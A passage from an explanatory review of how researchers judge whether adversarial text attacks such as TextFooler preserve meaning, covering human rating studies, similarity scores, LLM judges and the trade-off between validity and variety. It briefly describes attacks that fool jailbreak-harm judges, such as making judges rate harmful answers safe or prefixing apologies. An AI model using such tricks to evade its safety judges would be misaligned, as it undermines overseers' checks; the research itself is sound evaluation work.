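| Study | What counted as a pass | Pass rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | People gave the original and altered versions the same label | 92 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | A participant chose the dataset's label | 86 |
| Asthana and colleagues | The median of five scores was on the correct side of neutral | 43 |
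| Wang and colleagues | At least four of five raters chose the original label | 37 |

The rules probably explain much of the gap, but they cannot explain all of it because the studies used different texts and attacked different models. For example, a review that became vague had an even chance of passing when people had to choose between positive and negative, but would fail if its median score was neutral. The last figure covers only texts that had already fooled three models, and these may include unusually many real reversals.

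Ten people in a study by Morris and colleagues also rated TextFooler's output less favourably than its designers had. None of these figures is TextFooler's definitive validity rate. A percentage of valid texts means little unless the study also reports the question raters answered, the rule for combining their answers and the result for unaltered texts.

### Text rewritten by language models

The attacks in these studies mostly changed a few words or letters. A large language model can rewrite the whole text, which usually produces fluent sentences but gives raters many more differences to check. Telling the model to preserve the meaning does not guarantee that it will. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

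Ordinary paraphrases, which are not meant to fool a model, are a useful control because they help show whether a middling score comes from the attack or from rewriting in general. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), people compared rewritten abstracts of scientific papers with the originals, on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning). One attack's abstracts scored about as well as ordinary paraphrases, while another's averaged below 1.

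For some tasks, asking people for the label cannot work. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), a language model rewrote invented life stories to make them seem true. People who then judged whether the stories were true did no better than chance. The rewritten stories were still false, because the label depends on whether the events happened, not on how the story sounds. The attack was therefore still valid despite the judges' mistakes, which showed that it had fooled people as well.

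Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, therefore checked instead whether rewriting preserved the story. People and a language model rewrote true and false accounts to fool a lie detector. A separate group of 349 people read three-sentence summaries of the original accounts and rated how realistically a rewritten text followed from each summary. They also rated some of the originals this way as a baseline. Each summary-text pair received about three ratings.

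On average, the model's rewrites followed from the summaries as well as the originals did, but the human rewrites followed less well. Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, 24% of the total, and none of the model's. Some of the model's rewrites may have changed the story and stayed in the study, because a good average does not show that every text is valid.

A summary also leaves out most of the details that could change. In one published example, the original describes picking up a niece at about nine in the morning and deciding to forget about dieting over breakfast. The model's version omits both details, but it could still follow realistically from a short summary of a day out with a niece. The check is better suited to catching a different story than a missing detail, which matters because lie detectors may rely on details.

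The task also determines what must stay the same. For *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025), researchers had a language model change the sentiment of tweets about conspiracy theories. They used manual review and other models to check that the tweets still conveyed a conspiracy theory. A sentiment study would have to reject these changes.

### Other tasks, readers and languages

Much of the human evidence comes from crowd workers reading short English reviews, and sentiment is one of the easier things for them to judge. When Wang and colleagues trained 100 workers for each task, 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for the inference task. A high pass rate for altered reviews therefore does not show that similar changes are valid in a task where the answer depends on exact wording.

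Specialists may also notice changes that other readers miss. Suppose an attack replaces "significant" with "considerable" in a scientific abstract. Most people would accept the words as synonyms, but a statistician might object, because "significant" can refer to a statistical test and "considerable" to the size of an effect.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help people spot an alteration, though. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers with experience of academic writing found synonym replacements hard to detect, even when they knew to expect an attack. A change is easier to miss in a full paper than in a 50-word review, and missing it doesn't show that the paper's claims stayed the same.

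Some researchers do the rating themselves. For *SPARTA* (2025), the researchers labelled 310 pairs of original and altered prompts and settled doubtful cases by discussion. Researchers are knowledgeable raters, but settling cases by discussion hides how often people would disagree on their own.

Other languages allow different alterations, so annotators need to be asked different questions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a test set for Tibetan, whose script contains many syllables that look alike. Three annotators compared each altered text with its original on a five-point scale, and the text was kept only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

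That rule is strict, but the scale combines appearance with meaning. Annotators could give the top score if they saw no change after looking carefully for five seconds, or if the meaning was unchanged. A look-alike syllable could therefore get the top score from all three annotators even if it turned the word into a different one.

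## Similarity scores and language models as judges of meaning

An attack may try hundreds of candidates for a single text, far more than people can read. Most attacks that replace words therefore use a second model to score how similar each candidate is to the original. The attack accepts a candidate only if its score reaches a threshold. More recently, researchers have also asked large language models to judge directly whether the meaning has changed.

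### Cosine similarity

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice in text attacks, produces 512 numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is to treat them as arrows and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

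Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers, one for how much a sentence is about films and one for how favourable it is. A sentence that ranks a film among an actor's best work gets (10, 2). Changing "best" to "worst" gives (10, −2). The cosine is (10 × 10 − 2 × 2) / (√104 × √104) = 96/104, or about 0.92. An attack with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the change because the sentences' shared topic dominates the score.

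The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, but sentences with opposite meanings can still have similar embeddings, just as opposite words can have similar word vectors. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attribute this to training that consists largely of predicting text from its surroundings, because "good" and "bad" appear in the same surroundings. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. The similarity was 0.89 when "good" was replaced with "tasty" instead, so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

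Herel and colleagues built another encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including reviews marked positive or negative. It scored "bad" at 0.63 and "tasty" at 0.95. They then ran TextFooler, the word-replacement attack by Jin and colleagues, with either the Universal Sentence Encoder or the new encoder as the check, and asked five people whether the altered texts still had a similar meaning. On short film reviews, people said yes for about 43 of 100 successful examples with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 69 of 100 with the new one. An encoder trained this way should be good at detecting a changed opinion, but may be worse at detecting that a review now praises the photography instead of the acting.

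### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a measure that compares texts token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. It was meant for scoring a model's writing against a reference text, and *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) describes using it for that purpose. Designers of text attacks use it to compare an altered text with its original, as follows:

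1. The language model BERT computes an embedding for each token, taking the surrounding words into account.
2. For each token in the altered text, find the highest cosine similarity with any token in the original. The average of these is the precision, P.
3. Do the same for each token in the original. This average is the recall, R.
4. Combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If an attack changes one word in a seven-word sentence, the other six still have near-perfect matches. Suppose those six each score 1 and the swapped pair, "worst" and "best", scores 0.7. Then precision and recall are both 6.7/7, so the BERTScore is about 0.96. In a 100-word review, the same change would give a score of 0.997.

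Sentence embeddings have the same weakness, since one changed word changes the embedding less as the text gets longer. TextFooler reduces the problem by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change.

### Errors in the model that checks validity

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) defines a second-order adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model checking validity, whereas a first-order example keeps the meaning and fools the model under attack. In one example, the model under attack classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side, the second says that two men are sitting down, and the model correctly predicts that the second follows. An attack then changes the second sentence to say that two women are standing. The model now predicts a contradiction, which is also correct,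 but the encoder scores the two versions of the sentence as similar, so the attack is counted as a success.

The attack's search makes second-order examples more likely because it looks for changes that alter the classifier's answer but barely affect the similarity score. Replacing "best" with "worst" does both, because the classifier registers the difference in meaning much more than the encoder does.

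To measure the weakness, Morris attacked the similarity models themselves. He replaced at least three words in each text with dictionary antonyms and counted how often the similarity score stayed above the threshold. He compared this count with the number of adversarial examples that a synonym attack found at the same threshold. He repeated this over many thresholds and gave each similarity model a rating from 0 to 1. A model rated higher if, as the threshold fell, it let through many of the synonym examples before many of the antonym ones. Ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and from 0.29 to 0.59 for BERTScore. The encoder rated higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, although in one the gap was only 0.001.

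Morris also found the ordinary examples more than twice as often as the second-order ones, and suggested that most examples from published attacks may be first-order. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it required replacing three words with their opposites, when replacing one can be enough to reverse a review. Morris also assumed that the synonym-based examples were valid without having anyone read them.

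### Five attacks rated by people

In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the output of five word-replacement attacks and removed the examples whose meaning had changed, first according to human readers and then according to GPT-4. The success rates in the table are percentages of the texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly.

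| Attack | Reported success | Average BERTScore (%) | Success after human check | Success after GPT-4 check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T | 80.1 | 95.7 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| PWWS | 87.6 | 94.7 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| Faster Alzantot | 94.3 | 95.3 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 96.0 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| BAE | 99.6 | 95.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 |

All five attacks averaged more than 94% on BERTScore, yet people rejected between 44% and 88% of their successful examples. Some of the worst attacks scored highest. TextFooler had the highest BERTScore but the second-lowest success rate after the human check. BAE's texts were the most similar to their originals according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, but people rated them the least valid. BAE's language model could fill the gap in "I ___ this movie" with either "like" or "hate".

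The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. The raters were five of the paper's authors, who were proposing a replacement for similarity scores. The instructions they shared with GPT-4 marked the changed words, which drew attention to them. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many examples people rated in this comparison, which dataset the examples came from or what score counted as valid. Still, Herel and colleagues found that people rejected most of TextFooler's successes on all four of their datasets with the Universal Sentence Encoder as the similarity check.

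### A small judge trained on GPT-4's ratings

After GPT-4's check, the success rates were within 7 percentage points of those after the human check. Running GPT-4 on every candidate would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLM judge to imitate it:

1. They ran three attacks on 15,300 texts from five datasets and collected about 13,800 successful examples.
2. GPT-4 rated each example from 1 (a completely different meaning) to 5 (an identical meaning) and gave a short reason.
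3. They trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to produce both the reason and the rating. They used about 12,000 examples for training and kept the rest for validation.

These validity ratings correlated only weakly with BERTScore, at 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both rank the examples in the same order. The correlation was 0.69 for long film reviews but only 0.16 for one set of very short ones. In long reviews, both measures probably fall as an attack changes more words, but in a short review the choice of word matters more than the number of changes.

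Zhou and colleagues then used the small judge during the search. The next table gives average results for four attacks on short film reviews. GPT-4 checked the finished examples.

| Check during the search | Success before GPT-4 check (%) | Success after it (%) | Share of successes GPT-4 rejected (%) | Seconds per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attack's usual checks | 86.2 | 25.6 | 70 | 2.9 |
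| BERTScore of at least 0.95 | 22.9 | 9.1 | 60 | 8.1 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 26 | 7.3 |
| Small judge, at least 3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 28 | 34.1 |
| Small judge, at least 4 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 19 | 64.9 |

Using the small judge with a cut-off of 3 yielded the most examples that GPT-4 accepted, but each took about twelve times as long to find as with the usual checks. The strict encoder threshold had a similar rejection rate and left very few examples.

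GPT-4 is a poor choice of evaluator here, because the small judge was trained on its ratings and may have learned its mistakes. Pasini and colleagues had the same problem when they used one oracle to both train and grade their web attacks. In one example that Zhou and colleagues present as an improvement, the description of a show changed from "really wasn't worth seeing" to "almost wasn't needed seeing".

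The BERTScore result is also puzzling. With the usual checks, the average score was already 95.6%, so fewer than half of the examples could have scored below 90%. Yet a threshold of 0.90 cut the success rate by more than half, from 86.2% to 42.4%. The threshold and the reported averages may use different versions of the score.

### What 99% agreement means

On a scale with only five points, GPT-4's ratings were identical to people's 72% of the time and within one point 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe the ratings as highly consistent based on the 99% figure, which counts a one-point difference as agreement.

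Raising the minimum rating by one point can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. When TextFooler attacked BERT on short film reviews, its success rate was 93.9% before any validity check. Requiring a rating of at least 2 from the small judge reduced this to 50.3%, and requiring at least 3 reduced it to 16.0%. Two judges that always differed by one point would count as agreeing perfectly, but one could accept three times as many examples as the other.

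The 99% figure is also less impressive because most ratings are low. In the same test, the small judge gave about 46% of the successful examples a 1 and 37% a 2. A judge that gave every text a 2 without reading it would be within one point of the small judge's rating at least 83% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between the human and GPT-4 ratings. Their test compares the overall distribution of ratings, so it could produce the same result even if GPT-4 assigned the right mix of ratings to the wrong texts.

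The small judge agreed exactly with people 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. That is surprising for a model trained to imitate GPT-4, which it matched only 66% of the time. Without the number of texts behind these figures, it is hard to tell whether the small judge is better than GPT-4 or the difference is due to chance.

GPT-4's ratings look more useful for estimating how many of an attack's examples are valid than for deciding about a particular one.

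### Why TextFooler gets both 18% and 86%

After the human check by Zhou and colleagues, TextFooler's success rate was 17.8% of all attempts. In the 378-person study, people gave the correct label to 85.9% of its successful examples. The different denominators explain almost none of this gap. TextFooler succeeded on 98.8% of attempts before the check by Zhou and colleagues, so people accepted 18.0% of its successes.

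The table reports the studies in the same terms and adds two results from Herel and colleagues, who used the Universal Sentence Encoder as the check in both.

| Study | Texts | What people decided | Successful examples that passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and service reviews of up to 50 words | Is this text positive or negative? | 86 |
| Herel and colleagues | Short film reviews | Do the two texts have a similar meaning? | 43 |
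| Zhou and colleagues | Not stated | How well does the altered text keep the meaning, from 1 to 5? | 18 |
| Herel and colleagues | Longer Yelp reviews | Do the two texts have a similar meaning? | 8 |

The question seems to explain much of the difference. In one of Morris's examples, a review says that a film may please people who love loud pop songs but that young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. The altered version says that it may displease people who hate such songs and that old fans will leave. The altered review makes different claims but is still negative.

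Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked how well meaning was preserved. TextFooler averaged 2.47 on their four-point scale, between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. Herel and colleagues required an average of at least 2.5 on a four-point scale, but the two scales are worded differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the larger study, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, does not show that TextFooler usually keeps the meaning.

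The task may differ too, because Zhou and colleagues used both news articles and reviews in their other tests. Length probably explains some of the gap between the two results from Herel and colleagues. In a long review, an attack can change more words and readers have more chances to notice a difference, but the similarity score barely changes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled differently. They chose roughly equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts where they could, so their results do not reflect the mix that TextFooler normally produces. The label result is more relevant for a sentiment classifier, but the lower figures matter when researchers claim an attack preserves meaning.

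### An LLM judge compared with two people

A study from August 2026 tested an LLM judge on altered questions. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, looked at language models that answer questions from a supplied document. An attack reworded the question to make the model give an answer that the document did not support. The attack counted as a success only if the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decided that the two questions were equivalent. Its instructions required that

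- each question entails the other,
- the new question leaves out nothing important and adds nothing irrelevant,
- specialist terms keep their meaning, and
- both questions have the same correct answer.

Two people applied the same rules to 150 randomly chosen examples. Sharma and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck. If p is the share of cases in which they agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

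κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. An invented set of 100 pairs shows how it works.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 pairs, so p = 0.84. If each had accepted the same number of pairs but decided independently, they would have agreed on half, because 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.68. If both had accepted 90 pairs, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11.

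In the study, kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. With 150 examples, each figure could easily be off by 0.1, so these differences are no evidence that the judge was better or worse than a second person. The limited agreement between the two people also shows that equivalence is hard to decide, even with written rules.

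Of the pairs that the judge accepted, one person accepted 82% and the other 89%. The judge seems to have wrongly accepted one of the published examples. The original question was about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake, and the altered one was about the "leading theory" of what triggered it. According to the document, investigators first suspected one fault and later settled on another, so the two questions could have different correct answers.

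The judge was still much stricter than cosine similarity. Sharma and colleagues tested one token-replacement attack with similarity thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99. Even at 0.99, the judge rejected 75% of the attack's successes against one model and 80% against another. The paper reports these rates as 60% and 67% because it counts them as shares of all attempts. The fractions suggest only 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the judge rejected at least three-quarters of the successes at every threshold.

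### Judges of harmful answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about LLM judges. It examined attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually rely on a judge model to decide whether an answer to such a request is harmful. The audit compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models.

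Another judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful before people labelled them. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages.) The researchers then selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57%, depending on which of two figures in the paper is correct.

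Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

The audit also describes earlier work on deliberately misleading judges. Li and colleagues (2025) found attacks that made judges classify every harmful answer as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

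### How far the audit applies to altered text

The near-chance accuracy does not apply to judges of meaning. The audited judges decided whether a model's answer was harmful, while a validity judge compares an altered input with its original, which can help it spot what changed. The sample was also unusually difficult because it left out answers that the first judge had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, and other judges may make the same mistakes as the first. Some disagreements may also come from different definitions of harm, since the human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

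An attack that tries many rewordings gives a validity judge many chances to accept an invalid one. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, can make up to 10,000 attempts at a request, which gives a judge similar chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Sharma and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 examples across attacks, and the judge may make more mistakes among the successful examples than in that sample.

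Shared errors are also likely to matter. If the two models that filtered *TaeBench* tend to misjudge the same comments, the second adds less protection than it seems to. An edit that causes an error in the model under attack may also cause one in the judge, since both process the altered text.

The audit's correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of the pairs it accepts that people confirm. With a reported success rate of 50% and a precision of 82% to 89%, the corrected rate would be 41% to 45%. The precision should come from successful examples of the same attack. Labelling 200 of them would usually be enough to estimate it to within about 5 to 7 percentage points.

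## What stricter checking does to the number and variety of examples

A stricter check rejects more invalid examples, but it usually rejects some valid ones too. In 2020, Morris and colleagues tightened the checks in the TextFooler attack until people agreed, on average, that its examples kept their meaning. The attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

### Setting thresholds by asking people

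The team began with examples from TextFooler and from an older attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The older attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. Ten crowd workers compared each altered text with its original and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 the team required.

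They then tightened TextFooler's checks in three steps:

1. People judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From their answers, the team set the minimum similarity between word vectors at 0.9. TextFooler had used 0.5.
2. With that rule in place, the team generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and people rated 100 examples at each. The team chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning survived.
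3. A grammar checker discarded any candidate that introduced an error.

The attack applied all three checks during its search. The model under attack was BERT, trained separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
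| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The examples were clearly better, although Yelp reviews still fell just short of the pass mark. Even with an average above 4, some individual examples may have changed the meaning. The raters were also an imprecise standard, since an average of only 5.6 out of 10 chose the most popular rating on the strictly checked examples.

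With stricter checking, the share of examples with new grammatical errors fell from 20–61%, depending on the dataset, to zero. This was inevitable because the same tool filtered the examples and counted the errors. People's accuracy at telling altered film reviews from real ones also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This is more independent evidence that the examples improved.

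### Which check removed the most

The team also removed one check at a time and ran the attack again. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Check removed | Long film reviews | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Grammar | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
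| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

(The paper gives the MNLI rate with every check as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results.)

The word rule accounts for most of the drop. Without it, and with the sentence threshold still at 0.98, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of long film reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler. A sentence threshold that seems strict can therefore accept almost all examples on long texts.

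These results show which rule rejected the most examples, but not whether each rule's rejections were correct. To find that out, people would have had to rate the examples that reappeared when each rule was removed.

### Better searching or looser rules

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack. But TextFooler's rules were looser, so Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under the same rules, using short film reviews. With TextFooler's original rules, its search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. The first figure is 86.6% in the main results. With the strict rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%.

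Changing the rules therefore moved the success rate by about 80 percentage points, and changing the search method moved it by at most 4. The genetic search was also far slower. Under the strict rules, it queried the model about 4,430 times on average, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to ten search methods and three sets of rules. Against BERT on short film reviews, the methods' success rates ranged from 17% to 22% under the first set of rules, 49% to 82% under the second, and 53% to 66% under the third. The genetic algorithm looked weaker here. It beat a simpler method, which keeps the eight best candidates at each step, in only 1 of 15 comparisons.

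The sets of rules also drew their replacement words from different sources, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gaps between them. The second set used HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The PSO attack in the 378-person study by Dyrmishi and colleagues uses the same dictionary, and people mislabelled more than a third of the attack's texts, so some of the second set's high success rate probably came from invalid examples.

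The search method matters little under strict rules because there are so few replacements to search, according to *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021). Among the 65,713 words in the usual list of vectors, the average word has 0.72 possible replacements at a similarity of 0.9. Words with at least one replacement have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words (0.72/2.63) can be changed.

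If a text has W replaceable words with T options each, an attack can produce (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word review in which every word had 50 options, that number would have 35 digits. If only five words are replaceable and they have far fewer options, it is about 630. With so few versions to try, a method that repeatedly picked permitted words at random succeeded on 17.3% of short film reviews, about as often as several more elaborate methods.

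Berger and colleagues conclude that the rules are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. That seems right, but the rules may not be too strict for judging validity. If most of the rejected replacements changed the meaning, the task itself allows few valid ones.

### Training on 7,382 examples or 825

Morris and colleagues then tested whether the better examples were more useful for training. They attacked all 9,595 short film reviews in the training set. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to the original reviews and trained BERT on the result five times, from different random starting points.

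The larger set slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test reviews, and the smaller set slightly raised it. Neither set made the trained models significantly more robust when the team attacked them using 1,000 test reviews. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement from such training. Robustness varied considerably between training runs, so Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model on each set and happened to get a favourable result.

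The experiment can't show whether validity or quantity caused the difference in accuracy, because the loosely checked examples made up 43% of their training set and the strictly checked ones only 8% of theirs. Training on a random 825 of the 7,382 loosely checked examples would have separated the two explanations.

### Success rate, number and variety

The number of adversarial examples depends on both the success rate and how many texts the researchers attack. At the strict version's rate of 825 examples from 9,595 reviews, researchers would need to attack about 86,000 reviews to get 7,382 examples. That might be feasible because reviews are plentiful, but it would be harder in a field with only a few hundred labelled cases.

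More examples do not necessarily mean more variety. If the rules permit only a few replacements, attacking another 76,000 reviews may mostly produce the same replacements in new sentences. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of software tests for neural networks, treats the number of errors, their diversity and the validity of inputs separately.

The simplest measure of variety is the share of examples that are distinct. *HarnessLLM* (2025), a study of automatically generated software tests, counts two inputs as distinct if their text differs at all. This measure is easy to compute, but a single extra space makes an input count as new. *NoveltyBench* (2025) instead groups a language model's answers into classes, using a method learned from 1,100 pairs that its authors labelled by hand, so answers that differ only trivially, such as in tone or length, can count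 as one.

Other measures use the distance between examples. A common one averages 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of sentence embeddings, and a higher average means more variety. For adversarial text, this average can be high because the original texts differ. A review of a western and a review of a musical are far apart whatever the attack does to them, so a set can score as varied even if every example contains the same replacement. Comparing the changes instead of the whole texts would avoid this.

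Researchers can also sort failures into clusters and measure how many clusters a set reaches and how evenly it is spread among them. Coverage is the share of clusters with at least one failure. Evenness is usually measured by entropy. If pᵢ is the share of failures in cluster i and there are k clusters, then

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k.

Suppose two attacks each find 12 failures in four clusters. The first finds three in each cluster, and the second finds nine in one cluster and one in each of the others. Both have full coverage, but the first has an entropy of 1 and the second 0.60.

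A larger set tends to reach more clusters simply because it is larger. Researchers therefore cut the sets to equal size before comparing their variety, as *HarnessLLM* did.

### Valid examples that a strict check rejects

Morris and colleagues published ten randomly chosen attempts on short film reviews. The original TextFooler succeeded in nine and the strict version in one. Several of the lost examples deserved rejection, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But the strict version also found no acceptable alteration of a review in which the original had only changed a "passable" date film to a "presentable" one, which leaves the reviewer's opinion much the same.

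Later studies suggest that such losses were common. People accepted 18% of TextFooler's successful examples in the study by Zhou and colleagues and 43% in a test on short film reviews by Herel and colleagues. If the same shares applied here, between 16% and 37% of attempts produced a valid example before the checks were tightened. Afterwards, at most 10.6% did. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and settings, but it suggests that the stricter checks reduced the number of valid examples as well as invalid ones.

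A rule about individual words also shapes which valid examples remain. It permits close synonyms and excludes paraphrases that express the same thing in other words. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give two ways for a chatbot to decline a request: "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both are refusals, and a model that checks answers for safety should treat both as safe. One such model scored the first at 0.98 for safety and the second at 0.41. A check that compared the sentences word by word would probably reject the pair and so hide the failure. (A strict check of meaning might also reject it, because only the second sentence implies that the request was unsafe.)

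Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to filter their paraphrases instead. On a standard test of sentence similarity, over 90% of the pairs the model labelled highly similar were labelled correctly. This figure is the model's precision, which doesn't measure how many faithful paraphrases the model would discard. A filter that accepted only the ten most obvious paraphrases out of 1,000 could have perfect precision even if it discarded many other faithful ones.

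Filters can also favour one kind of change over another. In AdvGLUE, misspelled texts passed the human check more often than texts with replaced words, so misspellings make up a larger share of the final set than of the set the raters saw. This is a problem only if the check rejected valid replacements. Some replacements failed just because too few raters agreed, and a few of those were probably valid texts that people found harder to read.

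Raising the threshold of a weak check may do little to reduce the share of invalid examples it accepts. For *SPARTA*, researchers compared similarity thresholds on prompt pairs they had labelled. A threshold of 0.8 gave the best balance between accepting true paraphrases and rejecting other pairs, with a precision of 0.655. They chose 0.825 to reduce false acceptances, but precision rose only to 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were still not paraphrases.

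### Repeated mistakes that a loose check accepts

A loose check can make a set of examples both larger and more repetitive. If the check misses a particular kind of error, the search is likely to find that error repeatedly. An attack that learned to replace "best" with "worst" could add thousands of examples that all depend on the same weakness in the similarity score.

The grammatical errors that Morris and colleagues counted show this kind of repetition. They ran a grammar checker on 3,115 loosely checked examples and listed seven kinds of error that were much more common than in the original texts. Together, these rose from 67 cases in the originals to 1,054 in the altered texts. One kind, the wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "can't compares", rose from 25 cases to 328. Most of these errors do not change the meaning, but they show how often an attack can exploit a few gaps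 in its rules.

Invalid examples can also inflate a measure of variety, because there are many more ways to ruin a text than to reword it faithfully. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimates the variety due to errors in language model answers as Dₐ − D𝒸, where Dₐ is the average distance between all answers and D𝒸 is the average distance between correct answers only. Researchers could do the same for adversarial examples by replacing "correct" with "valid". If the average distance were 0.6 among all examples and 0.4 among the valid ones, a third of the apparent variety would come from invalid examples.

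Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine validity and variety in one number. They asked language models to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input, and two programs were equivalent if their results always matched. The simplest version of their measure is

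effective diversity = number of distinct valid programs / number of programs generated.

Accounting for validity changed the ranking of the models. Models without further training on human preferences looked the most varied when measured by distance between embeddings, but many of their programs did not run. Models trained on preferences produced more repetitive valid programs, but still scored higher on effective diversity because they produced many more valid programs.

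For their main comparisons, Shypula and colleagues used a second version that compares programs in pairs. As printed, it scores a pair 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise. This is a flaw, because a valid program paired with an invalid one counts as variety. If five of ten programs were valid but identical and the other five were invalid, 25 of the 45 pairs would score 1, for a diversity of 0.56, compared with 0.1 under the simple version. Their measure for creative writing avoids this problem by multiplying the distance between two texts by the validity of both.

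### Studies that measure validity and variety together

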